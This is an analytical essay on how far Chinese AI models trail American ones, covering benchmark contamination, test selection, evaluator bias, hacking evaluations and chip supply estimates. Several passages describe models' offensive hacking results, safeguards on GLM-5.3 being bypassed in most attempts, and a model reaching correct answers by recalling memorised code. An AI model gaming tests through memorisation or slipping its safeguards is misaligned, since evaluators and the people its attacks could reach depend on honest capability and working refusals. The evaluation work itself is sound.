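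Training aimed at well-known tests is harder to detect, because it can produce real skill. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then trains a single model to imitate them all. A laboratory that works this way will do best in the domains it picks, and it has a strong incentive to pick those that appear in public rankings. scaling01 suspects that similar targeting contributed to Chinese models' rapid rise on Artificial Analysis' index, whose tests measure publicly visible skills that are easy to train for.

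DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-V4* that the model's good results on MCPAtlas and Toolathlon, two tests with a wide range of tools, show that it does not depend on DeepSeek's in-house software. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on MCPAtlas and beat it on Toolathlon. These results only partly support the argument, because both are known tests and DeepSeek used the public version of MCPAtlas.

The three tests on which V4 Pro did badly point to a real weakness, though they don't show exactly what it is. CAISI describes ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench as held-out and uncontaminated, but doesn't say the same of the hacking test, which it built from challenges on a platform run by Arizona State University. Yet V4 Pro's disadvantage in odds is about as large on the hacking test as on the two held-out ones. If contamination were the main cause, the disadvantage should have been smaller on the hacking test, whose questions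 were easier to find.

An evaluator could get stronger evidence by giving one model both private tasks and public tasks of equal difficulty. A model that did much better on the public tasks would probably have seen them before. AutomationBench, Zapier's test of office automation, has 657 private tasks that could be used for this comparison. To distinguish targeted training from real weakness, the evaluator would need to put the same problems into a format that no laboratory has trained its models on.

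### Private tests and the index revision of October 2026

The same pattern had already appeared among open-weight models in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best of them, all Chinese, six points behind GPT-5.5, but the gap was much wider on the hardest tests. The three best open-weight models solved 4% to 12% of a set of research-level physics problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 27%. On a difficult test of programming and computer use, they scored 43% to 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

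Then, in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of held-out tests in its index to 40% in order to "prevent gaming", and dropped GPQA-Diamond because it no longer distinguished between the best models. On 27 October the company announced version 5, with two new benchmarks and three upgraded ones, and described it as the first version to rest mostly on private datasets.

The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 12 points behind on version 5, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Open-weight models from American and European developers fell too, so the drop was not limited to Chinese models.

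The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46. But Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro, so the best models anyone could download that day were DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both with 32 points. They were 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model from the same company.

IT之家 concludes that the revision removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. The results on individual tests give this little support. Five of the nine tests in version 5 have private questions or answers, and together they make up 60% of the index under Artificial Analysis' weighting. But the two tests on which IT之家 found the most glaring gaps have neither. On HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 very difficult academic questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science,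 a set of computer-based research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. HLE-Diamond counts for a tenth of the index, so it accounts for about three of the 12 points.

Chinese models did better on one of the private tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes FrontierCode 2.0 as 132 programming tasks, graded on whether the people who maintain the software would accept the model's change. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%. With 132 tasks, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, so the last three models were about level.

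Kimi K3.1 Pro also led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent test, with 67%, which it could not have done if it were generally unable to handle long tasks with tools. The new index seems to have widened the gap mainly by using harder tests and giving them more weight. Contamination could also have raised the earlier scores, because old public tests have had more time to leak into training data than new or revised ones. A point on version 4.3 is not equivalent to a point on version 5, so the wider gap does not mean that Chinese models fell four times as far behind.

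### How Moonshot chose tests for Kimi K3

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 tests. By scaling01's count, the model beat three American models on some or most of them, winning 30 against Claude Opus 4.8 (released 49 days earlier), 19 against GPT-5.6 Sol (seven days earlier) and 12 against Claude Fable 5 (37 days earlier). Taken at face value, the results put Moonshot ahead of OpenAI and less than two months behind Anthropic.

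The mix of tests explains much of this. Twelve covered agent tasks, twelve covered image understanding, eight covered coding, and only three covered reasoning and knowledge. None covered hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and there was no serious mathematics apart from what appears in broader exams. None measured how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, Kimi K3 needed to reach an answer.

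Kimi K3's win over GPT-5.6 Sol depends especially heavily on the choice of tests. If Moonshot had replaced two of the 19 tests Kimi K3 won with two that it loses, the score would have been 17 out of 35, and OpenAI's model would have come out ahead. Such tests were easy to find. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, early results from Epoch AI put Kimi K3 behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Kimi K3 also scored well below the best American models on the joint British and American tests of hacking ability.

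scaling01 accepts a narrower claim, that Kimi K3 was comparable to the American frontier at coding. It led every other model, Fable 5 included, in a public ranking of web page design. Along with Fable 5 it was also at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. An analyst interested in whether China can speed up its own AI research would care about that last skill more than about any average.

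Independent indexes have the same problem in a milder form. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points in July, one more than Opus 4.8 and three fewer than Fable 5. The analyst scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index at that time. The analyst regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI, on which Kimi K3's lag was three or four months longer. When scaling01 extended the trend lines, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index, but never on the ECI.

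The ECI score that scaling01 calculated for Kimi K3 is also based on an uneven mix of tests. Of the eight groups of tests, five measure mathematics or academic and factual knowledge, only two involve agent tasks, and none measures the understanding of images. The two indexes differ partly because one gives more weight to Kimi K3's strengths and the other to its weaknesses.

### Test software, token budgets and hosting

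Two evaluators can run the same test on the same model and get different scores. DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI measured 74%. For the American model Opus 4.6, the figures are 80.8% and 79%. Opus therefore leads by 0.2 points on DeepSeek's figures and by five points on CAISI's.

To fix a bug, a model needs software that lets it read files, run commands and see the results. DeepSeek used its own program, which allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. CAISI used a standard agent program called Inspect and stopped each attempt after 500,000 tokens, counted by a weighted formula. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators' and that these differences are the likely reason.

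CAISI gave every model the same program and token budget. This treats them equally, but it puts a model at a disadvantage if it needs more tokens to reach an answer or was trained with different tools. If V4 Pro ran out of tokens much more often than Opus 4.6, part of the five-point gap reflects efficiency rather than what each model can eventually solve. Both matter in practice, but an attacker with plenty of computing power would care mainly about what a model can eventually solve.

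A model's score depends heavily on how much reasoning it does. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Pro solved 31.7% of the February mathematics contest with reasoning switched off and 95.2% at its highest setting. IT之家 reports that an American model, Claude Opus 5.5, gains 23 points on Artificial Analysis' index between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. That gain is almost twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

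Prompts and faulty test questions have smaller effects on scores. For mathematics, DeepSeek specifically instructed V4 Pro to give a rigorous proof of each answer. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 67.9% on all tasks and about 72% on a subset that excludes unreliable tasks.

Many newer tests also need another AI model to grade the answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. For its test of office work, which makes up 15% of version 5, it uses two panels of three models to limit each model's bias towards its own family. All six models are American, so the panels would not correct for the bias if American models tend to give higher scores to one another's style.

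Evaluators must also decide where to run the model. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, so a slow or badly configured commercial service could not have caused a low score. DeepSeek tested its rivals through other companies' services. It left some results blank for Moonshot's and Z.ai's models because their servers were too busy, and it left GPT-5.4 out of its long-document tests because many requests got no reply.

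Hosting also affects whether test questions stay secret. CAISI could test V4 Pro without DeepSeek seeing the questions, but to test a closed model, an outside evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Any held-out questions that leak this way benefit closed models, which are mostly American.

### Tests and their eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and the chip industry, argue that it is a mistake to track the gap over time by giving every model the same tests. In their view, people design each benchmark to separate the models of its time, developers then improve their models until nearly all of them do well on it, and after that its scores show little about which models are ahead.

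One study divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling from 2022 to 2024, then reasoning, then agents. Each era begins with an advance by a closed laboratory. Others then work out what it did, copy it and catch up. The study used a separate set of tests for each era and found that open models matched each era's first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before.

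This helps explain the split in CAISI's table. If graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics belong to the reasoning era, V4 Pro had caught up on that era's tasks by April 2026 but was still catching up in newer kinds of work. This also suggests that an index of old tests will show a small gap just when a new era has opened a large one.

The finding that catch-up time halves is weaker than it sounds. Three eras give only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the eras and the models themselves. They picked the tests by what they call a combination of personal taste and popularity. They also measure only the time until an open model matches the first closed model of the era, and by then the closed laboratories may have released several better ones. The trend does not measure Chinese progress, because the study compares open models with closed ones, and the open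 model in its first era was Meta's Llama 2.

### Whether CAISI's estimate is impartial

CAISI belongs to a department that wants American AI to dominate, and its estimate of the gap was among the longest of the year. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate. V4 Pro is public, so anyone can rerun the six tests on which it matched Opus 4.6, but the dispute is about the other three. One of those, PortBench, is a private test that belongs to CAISI. The ARC Prize Foundation owns the questions for another, ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI averages the scores differently from the foundation's official method. As of May, CAISI had not published a full description of PortBench or of CAISI's statistical method.

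CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its tests before it saw the results. This prevents an evaluator from dropping tests that produce an unwelcome answer, but not from choosing tests on which it expects a rival to do badly. CAISI had some basis for such expectations, because its September 2025 evaluation found earlier DeepSeek models well behind at software and hacking. Those two domains make up 40% of its weighting, but they are also obvious things for a security evaluator to test, so their inclusion is weak evidence of bias.

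CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test in which the model only answers questions. The match shows that the model was running properly, but not whether CAISI's agent software suited V4 Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, the only agent test both evaluators ran, their scores differed by more than six points.

Still, the gap remains if PortBench is removed, since V4 Pro was 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 and 14 behind at hacking. Epoch AI's index, built mostly from other tests, also placed V4 Pro close to GPT-5. CAISI published findings that favoured DeepSeek too, including that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Bias in the choice of tests could plausibly have added a month or two to the estimate, but it is unlikely to have created the gap.

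Claims that the gap is widening have much less support. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested after V4's release that the gap might be widening, but CAISI's text gives only a single figure of roughly eight months and no rate of change. V4 Pro took only nine of the 16 tests behind CAISI's trend lines, so their slopes depend on how well the statistical model links older tests to newer ones. Other measures show gaps narrowing. Between spring 2025 and April 2026, the lead of closed over open models on Artificial Analysis' index fell from about 13 points to six. On the ECI, the lead of American over Chinese models changed little in the first five months of 2026 and then narrowed.

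Mozilla's interest is the opposite of CAISI's, since it promotes open models and its estimate of a 4.4-month lag makes them look competitive. As with CAISI, that is a reason to compare the estimate with those of evaluators who have less at stake. It falls between Epoch AI's lenient and strict averages for open models, so it is plausible but towards the low end. Like those averages, it measures how far open models trail closed ones rather than how far China trails the United States.

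## Tests of hacking ability by the British and American institutes

Analysts writing threat assessments need to know how far a rival lags in the abilities that could do harm, and its overall lag is a poor guide to that. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. At hacking, however, it was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of only about four months. In autumn 2025, by contrast, hacking was one of DeepSeek's weakest areas in NIST's comparison.

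Most of the public evidence on dangerous abilities concerns hacking, partly because it is easy to test safely. An evaluator can let a model attack a simulated network, check automatically whether the attack worked, and repeat the test many times. Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon would take volunteers and a laboratory, and the evaluator would have good reasons not to publish the details. Governments also worry about hacking. In June the Five Eyes warned that AI would soon dramatically accelerate cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

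### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, six days after Axios declared that America's AI lead had been erased, UK AISI and CAISI published results for Kimi K3 on two hacking tests. They compared it with the best American models and with GLM-5.2, which had until then been the open-weight model most capable at hacking.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The evaluator gives the model a known flaw, and the model tries to turn it into a working attack. The test records how far the model gets through a series of milestones, ending with running the attacker's code on the target.

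Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 reached the final milestone on none of the 41 tasks, so its whole score came from partial progress. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. A model with no successes in 41 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, far below the American models' rate of nearly half.

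The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so its other nine runs must have averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of their ten runs. With only ten runs, Kimi K3's true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

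### Limits of the Kimi K3 tests

UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary and do not convert them into a lag in months. They published the results four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights, and they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

The restriction matters most for Kimi K3's overall hacking rating, which is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' ratings also cover other kinds of hacking. If Kimi K3 is unusually weak or strong at building attacks from known flaws, its rating understates or overstates its general hacking ability.

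Switching off the American models' safeguards is a fair way to compare the models' capabilities, but it exaggerates the advantage an ordinary criminal would get from using an American model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The simulated network is also easier to attack than a well-run real one. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts does not count against a model. Its designers also built in a route to the goal. All the models probably did better than they would against a well-run real network, but it is unclear whether real defences would widen or narrow the gap between them.

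Tests with a fixed token limit can also understate what a model could do for a determined attacker. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which measured models' hacking ability by how long the same tasks take human experts. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. With ten million, it had the same success rate on tasks that take 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that this task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the higher token limit raised the model's measured ability by as much as about ten months of progress.

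### How long the lag at hacking is

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, also from July 2026, puts the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. The higher figure comes from the simulated network attack, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

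The range fits DeepSeek V4 Pro less well. On the short tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older. In the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability. V4 Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months on that test.

UK AISI says the gap is narrower than the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The short tasks support this well, but the network results support it less because GLM-5.2's lag there is still within the old range. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

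Other estimates from the first half of 2026 are similar. Lyptus found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. By its estimate, the length of task that models can handle doubles in the same time, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reports that in June Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, estimated the lag at perhaps five to seven months.

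None of these estimates shows how quickly Chinese developers could match the next American advance. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, was an early test of this. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST put the model about four months behind the leading American systems. In November, Epoch's hacking index put it six to seven months behind, as Barry reported.

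| Estimator | Model | Lag at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, January–September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months on short tasks, at least 7 on the network attack |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on the network attack |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch's hacking index, in Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

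The two estimates for GLM-5.3 may disagree less than they appear to. Four months before its August announcement is mid-April, shortly after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. If Epoch also counted back from August, its estimate would put GLM-5.3 at the level of January or February, before the April jumps. If it counted back from November instead, the level would be that of April or early May, which agrees with the other estimate.

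The index is also imprecise. According to jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on AI research, the index combines about 15 benchmarks and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. With that much uncertainty about a single model, a difference of two or three months between evaluators is weak evidence of a real disagreement.

### Z.ai's figures and outside tests of GLM-5.3

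Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to EvoLink, an AI vendor. CAISI also measured 24% for GLM-5.2, which is some reason to trust Z.ai's set-up. If the new score is comparable too, Z.ai closed more than half the gap with July's American leaders in two months. GLM-5.3 has the same base network as GLM-5.2, so the gain came from later stages of training.

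The size of the lag in Z.ai's own figures depends on the benchmark. Its table shows closed models ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Z.ai's tests showed no lag on CyberGym, a benchmark of exploit detection, where GLM-5.3 had the best score of any model tested, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

In its own tests, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

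Anthropic has an interest in this result. It sells closed models and has restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the danger, so evidence that a rival's downloadable model is just as dangerous supports its policy. But the comparison is unflattering to Anthropic's product, and Z.ai also reported a large improvement.

The result does not mean that GLM-5.3 had reached the frontier, because Mythos Preview was four months old by August. The best American models in the joint July assessment completed about half of their attacks, far more than GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview completed in Anthropic's test, though the set-ups may have differed. Still, the joint assessment soon understated the best Chinese hacking ability. Kimi K3 had completed none of the 41 ExploitBench attacks, but within weeks another Chinese model could complete some.

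Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the newest American models. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Kimi K3 had been the first such model to complete any. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12, although the tests were not identical.

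Irregular also found that some scores may partly reflect memory. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so it is unclear whether memory raises Chinese models' scores more than American models' scores.

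### Relative lag and absolute danger

The danger from a model depends on what it can do to the computers people use, so a growing lag behind American models does not make the model less dangerous. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models, but it completed the simulated attack once. From that run, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

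Lower reliability also matters less when an attacker can try again. If Kimi K3's true completion rate is 10%, ten independent runs would give it a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated runs are also cheap, as UK AISI estimates that a network attack of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But repetition only helps a model that sometimes succeeds, and each failure on a defended network could alert the owner.

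The lag still gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI describes it as a period when those with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If open-weight models catch up in four months and a company takes six months to install the resulting fixes, it will be exposed for two months.

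Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, monitor how people use them or ban anyone. Users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

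A published model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, because attackers can build better software around it or give it more tokens. UK AISI did not try to tune its set-up to each open-weight model and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Defenders can also improve their use of the same models and run them privately at low cost.

### Biology and military use

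There is less public evidence on how Chinese models perform in biology. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the tasks in dual-use biology, which is research that could be used for medicine or weapons.

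UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. These results are for frontier models in general. A Chinese model a few months behind may well outperform experts too, but only a direct test could confirm it, and producing a weapon takes more than doing well on these tasks.

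None of these tests measures a model's military usefulness outside hacking. UK AISI cautions against using its hacking results to judge any other ability.

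## Estimating what cannot be tested: computing power, cost and unreleased models

Outsiders cannot test a model that a laboratory has not released or has not yet trained. To judge what Chinese developers could build next, analysts estimate how many chips those developers can use, calculate how large a training run the chips would support, and guess how capable the resulting model would be. The final guess is the weakest step, but the chip counts are also very uncertain.

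### From chips to training compute

The basic formula is

C = N × P × U × T

where C is the training compute in floating-point operations, N is the number of chips, and P is the peak number of operations per second that one chip can perform. U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak that the chips achieve in practice, and T is the training time in seconds.

DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, is a good example because DeepSeek published the inputs. Its technical report describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours.

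- Dividing 2.788 million chip-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours. That is 57 days, or 4.9 million seconds.
- An H800 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.
- At 17% utilisation, the total is 2,048 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.17 × (4.9 × 10^6), or about 3.4 × 10^24 operations.

This matches Epoch AI's figure for V3 only because the 17% utilisation was chosen to make it match. An analyst without Epoch AI's figure would have to guess the utilisation, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For example, the H800 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so the same run has a utilisation of 34% if measured against the 16-bit peak. Multiplying 34% by the 8-bit peak would double the estimate.

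Analysts can also check the result for V3 without counting chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published weights, but must rely on DeepSeek for the token count.

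Because the formula multiplies its inputs, overestimating the number of chips by 50% overestimates the compute by 50%. If all four inputs are 50% too high, the estimate is about five times the true value (1.5^4). Independent errors partly cancel, so if each input is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.3.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* multiplies the chip-hours reported for DeepSeek's V3 by 1.5, on the grounds that Chinese laboratories have strong incentives to underreport their use. But if DeepSeek needed 4.2 million chip-hours to train the same model on the same text, its utilisation was lower, at 11%, and the training compute was unchanged. The compute would be higher only if DeepSeek had also understated the amount of text.

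### From training compute to capability

Training compute is a loose guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, at 3.5 × 10^26 operations, about a hundred times as many as V3. On the ECI, Grok 3 scores 138.7 and the March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5. GPT-4, from 2023, took six times as much compute as V3 but scores 11 points lower.

Developers can also improve a model a good deal after the main training run. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139.4 in April 2025, and a July version scored 145.3. Epoch gives the same training compute for both, so an analyst who knew only the compute would have missed a gain of about six points, or about five months of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

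Compute estimates are more useful for judging how many large training runs, experiments and users a country's laboratories can support. For that, analysts need to know how many chips the laboratories have.

### How many chips China has

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, adds up four sources of supply.

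| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

China's total is about an eighth or a seventh of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch puts at 20 million H100-equivalents. A national total does not show how much computing power a single laboratory can devote to one model. V3's cluster, for example, was less than a thousandth of China's total.

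Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. But ChinaTalk's total is already out of date, because it includes no Nvidia H200s from legal sales. A US Commerce Department rule published in January 2026 allows licensed sales to China of up to half the quantity of the same product shipped to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). At a congressional hearing on 14 July, officials confirmed for the first time that H200s had begun shipping to China, Legis1 reported.

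Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 have differed by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000.

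Foreign parts may explain some of the difference. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, so it could assemble far more chips than China could make from scratch. Kessler was answering lawmakers who feared that China was catching up, and a low figure suited the department that runs the controls. But he also warned them against "a false sense of security".

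The number of finished chips depends on whichever part is scarcest. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that Huawei would run out of TSMC dies within nine months, but that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would be able to make enough to replace them. Counting dies alone would therefore suggest a rapid increase. Epoch finds that fast memory is now the bottleneck, and builds up its estimate for 2026 from the supply of memory:

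- 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory
- 430,000 with memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier
- 240,000 with fast memory made in China
- 80,000 with newly smuggled memory

That makes 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in the same year.

The conversion into H100-equivalents is another source of error. ChinaTalk counts each 910C as 0.77 of an H100, based on its specifications. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using 60% would lower ChinaTalk's figure for domestic production by 109,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and unstable, which lowers utilisation. The unit can also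 understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for running finished models.

Data centres offer a partial check, since they are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

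### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The report estimates the number in two ways.

In one calculation, Epoch starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing. Most of that total comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. The other involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The resulting median estimate is 530,000.

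The other calculation multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, which gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The greatest uncertainty in the first calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's median estimate is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Across that range, the number by which known cases must be multiplied falls from 10 to 1.25. A single discovery can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

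Epoch's total is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000, although Epoch assumes only 23% more chips. The rest of the difference comes from the type of chip. Epoch thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and one Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also train models on chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's median estimate of this computing power is about a million H100-equivalents, the largest of the four sources it counts. This source is also the hardest to measure. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million, with the low end more likely if press reports are accurate. The high end is hard to believe because it would give Chinese companies access to about half of the world's AI computing power.

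ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and data centres abroad. This is a weak reason to discount them. During training, most data moves between chips in the same cluster, and researchers can give instructions and collect the results over a slow connection.

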